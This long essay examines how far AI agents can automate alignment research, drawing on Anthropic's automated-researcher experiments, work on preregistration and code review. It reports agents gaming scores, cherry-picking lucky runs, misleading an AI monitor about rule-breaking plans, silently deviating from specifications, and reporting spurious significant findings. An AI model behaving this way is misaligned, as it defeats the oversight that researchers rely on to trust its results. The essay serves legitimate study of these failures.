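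OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases, from Decide to Communicate, to see what researchers delegate. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring. Researchers needed less help from colleagues as a result. Posts in a main technical-support channel declined, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

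That fits the proposed division of labor, but the measure somewhat exaggerates the fit. OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A training script can take thousands of tokens, while a recommendation to drop a project may take twenty. So agents could influence many decisions even if planning isn't a large share of their output.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging, so this figure doesn't measure how much time researchers spent helping. Still, it means that a researcher who hands over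 a day's work and returns in the evening will often find it unfinished or wrong.

The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Fuzzy tasks are the most likely to have an uncertain outcome, so the rates mainly describe work that is easier to check. The classifier may also count a task as successful when the result contains a silent error.

OpenAI published an update on November 18 that reports how often agents succeed with no human intervention at all. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

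| Time a person would need | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models probably explain some of the rise, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures how much each contributed. The difference may matter little to a team deciding whether to use agents, since the team can also learn which tasks to give them, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether agents will soon manage the tasks researchers still keep for themselves.

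The rates also vary widely by task. Agents succeeded unassisted in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users, compared with 79% of monitoring tasks. The claim that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", in a summary accompanying *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), is a misreading because the 75% includes tasks the agent completed after a person stepped in. If interventions are as common on these tasks as in OpenAI's earlier data on longer tasks, the share of outright failures could be far lower.

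Agent use kept growing over the same months. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. A task could therefore count as led by Claude even if a person corrected Claude several times, but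 OpenAI would not count that task as an unassisted success.

### How much of this applies to alignment research?

Very little of this evidence comes from alignment research. CORE-Bench covers computer science, medicine and social science, and RECLAIM draws on machine-learning papers of all kinds. None of the five ResearchGym papers is about alignment. OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organization. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment there rose by 77% between January and September, but that figure measures where people directed their effort rather than how well agents did the work.

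The direct evidence is more limited. Leike reports that Claude runs standard evaluations and fine-tuning mostly on its own in daily work at Anthropic, but he doesn't give a success rate. Anthropic's automated researchers carried out alignment experiments from start to finish, though they had a score to aim for.

Still, the execution skills should carry over fairly well. The flattery study uses ordinary tools to fine-tune a model and count its answers, much as many of the RECLAIM papers do. If Baek and colleagues' code and data were available, repeating their experiment would resemble the case in the middle row of the RECLAIM table, where the best agent succeeded 27% of the time, though a stronger model would probably do better.

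The study's own 12 runs have no published result to compare against. If the agent trains one copy on the wrong conversations, the output will still be a plausible percentage. Testing the code on questions with known answers would reveal a broken scoring script, but not a copy trained on the wrong data.

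## What happens when an alignment problem is reduced to a score?

The flattery study tests whether one behavior leads to another, so no particular percentage would count as success. If the team instead wanted a model that flatters less, it could choose a test of flattery and ask agents to improve the score. The agents could then search the literature, invent a training method, run it, read the result and try again, without a person judging any step. This is the strongest form of the division between people and AI, in which people choose the measure and agents do everything between the question and the score. Anthropic published two such experiments in 2026, using agents it calls automated alignment researchers.

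### Training a strong model with a weak one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the April experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising more capable systems, with a small model teaching a larger one.

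Researchers first train the small model on correct answers and record its accuracy. The small model then labels new examples, and the researchers train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (large model taught by small model − small model) / (large model taught with correct answers − small model).

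Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 80% of the time when it learns from correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% when it learns from the small model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the large model does no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

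Burns and colleagues warned that the stand-in may be easier than the real problem. Large models learn from text that people wrote, so they have seen human-level work on most tasks, and a weak teacher only has to draw that knowledge out. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out. Future systems may also be very good at imitating human errors, while today's large models may not be especially good at imitating the errors of small ones.

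In Wen and colleagues' version, a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught a model with 4 billion to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code. They submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example above, the two scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

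The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they could choose methods using the same test that scored those methods, which tends to inflate the best score.

Results on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging solutions to math problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The code result was still about double that of the researchers' methods. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code. It relied on the large model's unaided guesses, which were much weaker on code.

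The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. It corrects the teacher's labels using the large model's own preferences, which were too weak to correct much. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says that the results "vanished in production". That is accurate for this trial, but the researchers tried only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so we can't conclude much about the other methods.

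### Ten failures and one combined score

In August, Chen and colleagues published a broader experiment on ten alignment failures. For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of published methods, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the failure. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying the behavior of a stronger model, and another AI model read their code to enforce this.

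A method's score on each test is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model gets 0.5 and the trained one gets 0.8, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed 60% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of tests.

Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, and another closes 60% on all three. The first has a higher ordinary average, 63% to 60%, but its geometric mean is only 43%, while the second's is 60%. With the geometric mean, a method that leaves even one test at or below its starting point scores zero, so agents have to improve all of them.

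Using several tests mattered a great deal. The web version of the study on Anthropic's site describes a run in which agents working on prompt injection tried to improve their score on only one test. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on another, and it did worse than no training on a third. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each improved the score on their own test, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on the tests they hadn't used.

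With the full set of tests, the agents improved the combined score for every failure. Anthropic's original version of the paper gives these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
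| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
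| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Did the models really improve?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one test that the agents never saw. It had to test the same failure in a new setting. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as different failures, so a test of one wouldn't fairly check a fix for the other. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures.

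For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the held-out test and examined it with Petri, an AI auditing tool. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than fit the tests they were working on.

The evidence that a higher score means a safer model is weaker. In the web version, Anthropic reports auditing four methods for reducing deception, taken from different points in the ranking, and scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner did no better, at 5.7. A method from near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, although it had slightly improved the combined test score. On prompt injection,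 the middle method's improvement was 6.2 points and the winner's was 6.6. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern, but much of the later work may have raised the score without making the models noticeably safer.

The check on general ability was also fairly loose. Every method was tested on general knowledge, school math and following instructions, but it failed only if its score dropped by clearly more than chance could explain. With a few hundred questions per test, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the reward-hacking method also lowered the math score by 10 points. The original paper said that the methods preserved general capability, and a later version changed the wording to "largely preserving".

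### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130 at about $4 per agent-hour, not counting the GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single human idea could cost up to $1,200.

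Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' results, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20%.

The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which isn't surprising for untested training recipes. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives in a neutral setting. Much of the agents' advantage may come from being able to try things. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest either. They propose that people choose or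 build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the researchers' ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents a different human idea each didn't help either, because the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In April, by contrast, agents had made much faster progress when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. The August agents were newer and had a survey of the literature, but we don't know whether that explains the difference.

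Human ideas could still have been useful, because the agents had plenty of them from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Working on a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet had to reduce all ten failures at once and could do so only by creating training data. Petri audits scored the results. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

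This is more encouraging than the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent searched on the large model itself instead of reusing a method from a small one. But Sonnet chose its solution with the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic also claims that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training procedure, but that procedure has to cover far more than these ten failures.

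### Raising the score without solving the problem

In both experiments, some agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. In April, they exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept lucky runs, and got information about the correct answers that they were not supposed to have. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

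The August experiment had stronger defenses, and an AI monitor read the agents' work afterward. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Most of the others involved imitating the tests or misleading the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

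The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a separate test of agents that train other models, also found agents gaming their scores, including one that usually seemed to understand the rules.

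### The work left to people

People did much of their work before the agents started. They chose failures that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show. The failures also had to have public tests, which ruled out any too new or rare for anyone to have built one.

The researchers then checked each candidate test by reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the answers marked as correct were right, that the test differed from the others for the same failure, and that a bad response showed the failure itself and not a misunderstanding of the question. With at least three tests for each of ten failures, this meant reading roughly 1,500 items or more. Even then, if 5% of a test's questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, a random sample of 25 would include none of them more than a quarter of the time.

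The original paper said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". A later version rightly dropped that wording, since fallible people had chosen and approved the benchmarks.

People also had to anticipate shortcuts that broke no rules. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' highest-scoring method reached 48 on a combined score for ten kinds of harm, but it failed a check for excessive refusals. The best method that passed scored 22.

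Finally, people had to judge what a gain meant, including whether it would carry over to a production model and whether it justified making the model worse at following instructions. They also had to understand the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues say that understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have, so for now the agents' work meets the basic condition for delegation. They expect that agents that keep optimizing only for results will produce ideas that are harder to verify.

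### Is this kind of research already practical?

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is "already practical" for problems with a measurable outcome. In its summary of the same experiment, Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and says most alignment problems are much less neat. The two statements are compatible, but the first is easy to read too broadly. Chen and colleagues more cautiously say that automating research on well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term. They added "well-characterized" to their title after the original version.

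The evidence supports the claim for small open models and failures with several good tests. Agents found methods that worked on unseen tests and larger models, at a low cost. For production models, the evidence so far is one trial with no measurable gain and another that came close to Anthropic's own result on a narrow set of failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a production model would often receive.

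More serious failures may be harder to score. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a search could no longer try hundreds of methods at 30 minutes each. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Other questions may have no usable score. frmsaul gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which no test on today's models can settle.

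## Does an experiment plan fixed in advance make AI work checkable?

When a study has no score to improve, someone has to judge whether the result supports the conclusion, which is hard to do afterward. In the flattery study, an agent could reach three different conclusions from the same 12 runs by changing what it included, and a reviewer who saw only one analysis would probably accept it. An experiment plan settles these choices before anyone sees a result. A person approves a short plan, the agent carries it out, and a checker compares the plan, the code and the result.

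Fixing the plan in advance brings the checker's job much closer to a crisp task. People who disagree about whether it was reasonable to drop a run can usually still agree on whether the plan allowed it. The checker reads the code to confirm that it uses the models, data and exclusions in the plan, and reads the logs to confirm that this code produced the reported figures. The checker then applies the plan's decision rule to those figures. Scientists call it preregistration when they file such a plan publicly before collecting data.

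### A plan for the flattery study

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies that treat AI models as experimental subjects, as the flattery study does. Researchers give the exact version of each model, every prompt word for word, and the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. If an AI model grades the answers, they also give its version and its prompt. A plan for the flattery study might look like this:

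| Part of the plan | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on flattery makes the model state more falsehoods when a lie would help its role |
| Models | One open model in a named version; three copies at each of the four levels of flattery, with their random seeds listed |
| Data | The 5,000 approved conversations, in which no reply praises a wrong answer |
| Measure | Share of the 300 role-play questions on which a copy contradicts its own answer under neutral conditions; refusals don't count as falsehoods |
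| Check on training | The all-flattery copies must flatter the user in at least 80% of replies to 50 new prompts, or the study is void |
| Number of runs | 12 training runs, each scored once |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash or end with a training error above a set limit; the next listed seed replaces them before scoring |
| Decision rule | The hypothesis has support only if all three all-flattery copies score higher than all three no-flattery copies, and the averages differ by at least 5 points; otherwise the verdict is "no clear effect" |
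| Stopping rule | Stop after 12 scored runs, whatever they show |
| Permitted deviations | Technical fixes needed to make the code run, logged before scoring; any other change needs approval and makes the result exploratory |

The decision rule compares six copies, including three all-flattery copies. If flattery made no difference, any three of the six would be equally likely to score highest. There are 20 ways to choose three copies from six, so the all-flattery copies would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. But with so few copies, one unusual run can hide a real effect, so failing to meet the rule doesn't show that flattery is harmless.

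In the earlier example, the all-flattery copies averaged 8% on the role-play questions and the no-flattery copies 6%. Under this plan, the verdict would be "no clear effect". The agent couldn't drop the run that scored 13% unless that run's training error was above the limit, and it couldn't add the 200 questions about mistaken beliefs to get a larger effect.

A person can read this plan in five minutes, but judging whether it is good takes much longer. For example, they still have to spend the three hours on borderline cases of lying. Fixing the plan in advance lets them make the judgment once, without knowing which choice would favor which answer.

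That advantage disappears if the team has already seen results. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. A team that tried fifteen prompts may have chosen the one that happened to give the expected pattern.

### How far free choices can move a result

Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests on data that contains no real effect. At the usual 5% level, each test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive is

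1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Tests on the same data usually overlap, which lowers this figure, but an agent can easily run far more than 20.

Reporting only the best run causes a similar problem. If 20 runs differ only by chance, the best one looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. Suppose models trained with some method lie on 8% of questions, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between random seeds. The best of 20 runs would lie on about 4.3%, so an agent that reported only that run would seem to have nearly halved the lying, even though it hadn't improved anything.

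If 150 methods were equally good, the best would still look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average by luck alone. Anthropic's August experiment tried roughly that many methods for each failure. Those methods did differ in quality, so luck explains only part of the winners' lead. In April, some agents made this problem worse. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that trained models with many seeds, kept the best one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

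The choice of experiment matters as much as the choice of run. Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the tendency to let an unrelated number influence an estimate, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment that varied the model, the prompt, the question, the treatment of outliers and other details. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models with similar results and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

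Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when they can choose their own analysis. They simulated a trial of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant effect 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A test chosen in advance would have found one about 5% of the time. The data had nine outcomes, each measured twice, and testing all 18 once would give a false positive at most 60% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reached 98% because it could also choose which participants to include and how to set up the analysis.

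An agent's claim that the results didn't influence its choice of analysis doesn't help much in checking its work. On real survey data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna wrote that its further analyses were a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But when Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on hundreds of subsets of the data, it chose its original analysis about 2.4 times as often when that analysis looked significant. They also repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment with agents assigned opposite beliefs about immigration, and two newer models no longer slanted their results to match those beliefs. So some of these biases fade as models improve, but models still produce a striking result when asked for one.

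### What preregistration has achieved in human research

The most encouraging evidence comes from registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

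The fixed plan may not explain the whole gap. Journals can't reject a registered report because its result is negative, and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they are less sure of. A team that uses agents can copy the journals' rule by keeping every approved plan together with its result, even if the result is disappointing.

Parapsychology is an unusual test of plans fixed in advance because most scientists doubt that psychic abilities exist and so expect nearly all of the field's positive findings to be false. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies in the field's registry with unregistered studies in the same journals. The registered studies supported 16% of their hypotheses, while the unregistered studies supported 46.6%. Even 16% is well above the 5% expected from chance alone, and Wiseman and Watt note that a fixed plan doesn't correct other faults,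 such as poor randomization.

Other evidence is much less favorable. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported significant results just as often, and their effects were about the same size.

Wiseman and Watt suggest that the amount of scrutiny explains the difference. The administrators of the parapsychology registry asked for revisions to almost every plan, while most psychology registries leave researchers to police themselves. Their explanation fits the evidence fairly well, although none of these comparisons assigned studies at random. If it is right, a supervisor who only glances at an agent's plan before approving it will gain very little from the plan.

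Researchers also often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 early preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 had at least one change that they did not fully disclose. Some changes were trivial, but 12 studies had undisclosed changes to their exclusion rules and 13 to their analysis. Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses*, found a similar problem in preregistered meta-analyses, with a median of eight undisclosed deviations.

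Claesen and colleagues had trouble comparing the plans with the papers. They set aside another 11 plans because they couldn't identify the final version or it lacked basic details. In the rest, researchers often changed their terminology between the plan and the paper, or described the analysis too vaguely to tell whether it had changed.

AI agents have an advantage here because the checker can compare the plan with the code that ran. The checker can also compare the plan with the code before the experiment starts, when a mismatch is still easy to fix.

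Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, argues that once deviations from the plan are allowed, preregistration no longer helps readers judge how severely a study tested its hypothesis. This is a fair criticism of a change the agent makes after scoring, even if the agent discloses it, because nobody knows whether the agent would have made it if the result had been different. The criticism seems too strong for a change made before scoring, such as a smaller batch size to fit the available memory.

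### Anthropic's frozen method descriptions

Anthropic's August experiment put part of this into practice. Before training a model, each agent wrote a "mini-paper" describing the method, training data and settings, without any results. The system froze the text and later posted it beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew what had worked.

In one example, an agent proposed reducing sycophancy by challenging the model's first answer with a line such as "Are you sure?" and training the model to prefer a reply that stood by that answer. The mini-paper specified the loss function, the source of the questions and the learning rate.

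An AI monitor then compared the mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval applied only to that exact code, so the agent had to seek approval again if it edited a line. The scoring program would not score any method without approval.

This is stricter than anything in the psychology audits, but it covers less than a full experiment plan. The mini-paper needed no decision rule because benchmark scores determined which method won. It also didn't limit the number of attempts, so agents could resubmit an unchanged method and hope for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The flattery plan's rule of scoring each run once would forbid such reruns.

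Fixing a plan's description in advance also doesn't guarantee that the description is honest. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. One agent wanted to train on material that closely resembled the sycophancy test, and reasoned that it could defend this "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. A person who approves agents' plans would face the same problem, and later confirming that the code matched the plan would not reveal the deception.

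### Plans written by AI

People could save more time if agents also drafted the plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this. They used other models to extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of thousands of published papers. The model wrote a plan for each goal without seeing the criteria, and a copy of the original model graded each plan against those criteria. In a study that took 225 hours of their time, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals.

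Nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the preferred ones would have led to better experiments. Goel and colleagues also found early on that training made the plans much longer. They had to limit the length, because a longer plan is more likely to mention whatever a criterion requires and AI graders tend to score longer text higher.

The criteria can also be too easy to satisfy. In one of Goel and colleagues' samples, the goal is a fully automated way to improve the instructions that come with software tools, and one criterion is that the proposed method is fully automated. A model can meet this criterion by repeating the request. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *PaperGym* by taking the goal from a paper's background and the criteria from its method and experiments. They found that 3.7% of their criteria leaked into the question, compared with 12–34%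 in earlier data sets.

Wang and colleagues assume that a research plan has no verifiable answer. That makes judging a plan a fuzzy task, even if checking code against it is nearly crisp. An agent can help by drafting the flattery plan and listing the decisions it requires. But if agents learn to write plans that graders like, polish becomes weaker evidence that a plan is good, and the person approving it has to rely more on their own knowledge of what could go wrong.

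### When a fixed plan gets in the way

Anthropic's April experiment provides the best evidence against planning everything in advance. During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a fixed workflow: propose an idea, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyze and repeat. The agents did worse than they did without a workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the workflow led them to start a full training run, whereas agents without one first ran a small experiment to check the assumption.

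Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large list of specific ideas before the search began, which led to much worse results. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that chose ideas as they went could drop these after an early bad sign.

These observations come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not validate them at full scale. The August system imposed a fairly strict cycle of proposal, approval, training and scoring, and its agents still raised every combined score. The problem and the model were different, so we can't tell how much the extra structure limited the agents. The April evidence is mainly about how to search for a good method, and it doesn't show that agents should be free to decide what counts as success after seeing a result.

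Vaccaro's template leaves room for some learning during the experiment by allowing staged designs, in which researchers state in advance how an early result will change the next step. The flattery plan could start with a pilot on the original model and keep a set of harder role-play questions in reserve. If the model lied on fewer than 2% of the first set, the agent would switch to the harder set before training any copies.

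Fixing the plan in advance does not help if the plan measures the wrong thing. Suppose the all-flattery copies learn to play their parts with more enthusiasm. Asked to speak as a salesperson, they make bolder claims about the herbal tea, but they are no more likely to deceive someone who sincerely wants to know. The code follows the plan and the difference is well over five points, but the conclusion that flattery training makes models dishonest is still wrong. Someone approving the plan might have caught this, but a checker who only compares the code with the plan will not.

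Agents also don't always follow a plan exactly. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, received the same written specification for searching simulated detector data. The specification differed from the installed software in three places, and Claude Code silently corrected all three mismatches. Codex noticed that the program rebuilt the same waveforms for each of 100 simulated signals, so it made an optimization that nobody had requested.

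Most researchers would probably welcome both changes. But an agent that silently fixes a wrong software setting may also silently change an exclusion rule that looks like a mistake. Telling the agent to log every change helps, but the checker still has to compare the final code with the plan, because the agent may not log everything.

### Exploring freely and confirming once

One compromise is to let agents explore however they like and then test what they find in a separate experiment with a fixed plan. Simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues support this. In another version of the employment trial, where the program really did raise employment, they took the analysis each agent had chosen and ran the same code on 4,000 new data sets. When the new data contained no effect, these analyses gave false positives 4.1–5.9% of the time, about the rate expected of a sound test.

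The compromise can be somewhat less likely to detect a real effect than a test chosen in advance. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of data sets, while the agents' analyses detected an effect in 68% of new ones, partly because 12 of the 99 agents had settled on an outcome that the program didn't change. When the effect was 9.6 points, the two approaches did almost equally well.

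In the flattery study, an agent might spend a week trying different prompts, definitions and amounts of flattery. The team would then fix a plan and train six new copies with new seeds, three with flattery and three without. It would test them on 300 role-play questions that the agent had never seen. This requires half as many training runs as the original study, plus the work of writing and checking new questions.

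When there is no new data to use, Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on many subsets of the original data to see how strongly its choice of analysis depends on the result, then adjusting the result for that dependence. With 640 reruns per analysis, this cut GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to about 5%. But with 240 reruns, the corrected test detected the smaller employment effect only half the time. The method also needs enough data to divide up, which a study with 12 trained models doesn't have.

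Registering a plan separates exploration from confirmation only if the researcher hasn't already run the confirming test. A human researcher can run that test in private and register the plan only if it succeeds. Vaccaro discusses an objection by the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make a commitment more necessary, but concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie about what they tried.

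A team can enforce the separation more easily with agents than with people, because it controls what the agents can access. In the August experiment, Anthropic kept the held-out tests under a separate user account, where the agents couldn't read them. The team should also allow only one attempt. If an agent can try three unrelated false findings on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 14%, compared with 5% for a single finding. In April, Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit predictions suppressed their tricks only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

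A mistaken result can pass a test on unseen data, even when only one attempt is allowed, if the new data resembles the old. Wen and colleagues had set aside questions from other sources or at higher difficulty to check whether methods generalized, but some of the accidental patterns that the April agents exploited in the math and coding data also held in those questions. The researchers now recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new data sets.

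The same could happen with the 300 new role-play questions. If flattery training only made the copies role-play more enthusiastically, they would make bolder claims again, and the confirming run would lead to the same wrong conclusion. A better test would drop the role-play and have a user sincerely ask for advice in a situation where a lie would still benefit the model. But someone would have to suspect that role-play is the problem before thinking to run that test.

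## How many defects does human code review catch?

A fixed plan protects a study only if the checker notices when the code departs from it. In the flattery study, the checker might need to spot a single line that loads the wrong copy of a model, or one that counts refusals as falsehoods. Software engineers call this code review. Someone other than the author reads a change to a program and looks for faults before anyone uses it. For fifty years, researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly on code that other people wrote.

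The most useful figure is the detection rate, the share of a program's faults that a review finds. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real program. To estimate it, some researchers wait to see which faults turn up later, while others plant faults in a program and count how many the reviewers find.

### Formal inspection

The best-known early figures come from IBM. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure called inspection, in which a trained moderator leads a group of about four people through a program. The others take the roles of designer, coder and tester. Everyone first studies the material alone. At the meeting, one person paraphrases the program piece by piece, covering every branch, while the others look for errors. They write the errors down without discussing how to fix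 them. The moderator makes sure that the author fixes them afterward.

Inspection is slow. For systems software, Fagan suggested planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. He also suggested limiting sessions to two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. At those speeds, a team of four would spend nearly 60 person-hours on 1,000 lines of code, not including time to fix the defects.

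At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of a program of about 4,400 statements found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Later testing found another 8 per 1,000, and six months of use turned up no more, so inspection had found 82% of the known errors. In a systems programming project, inspection found about two-thirds.

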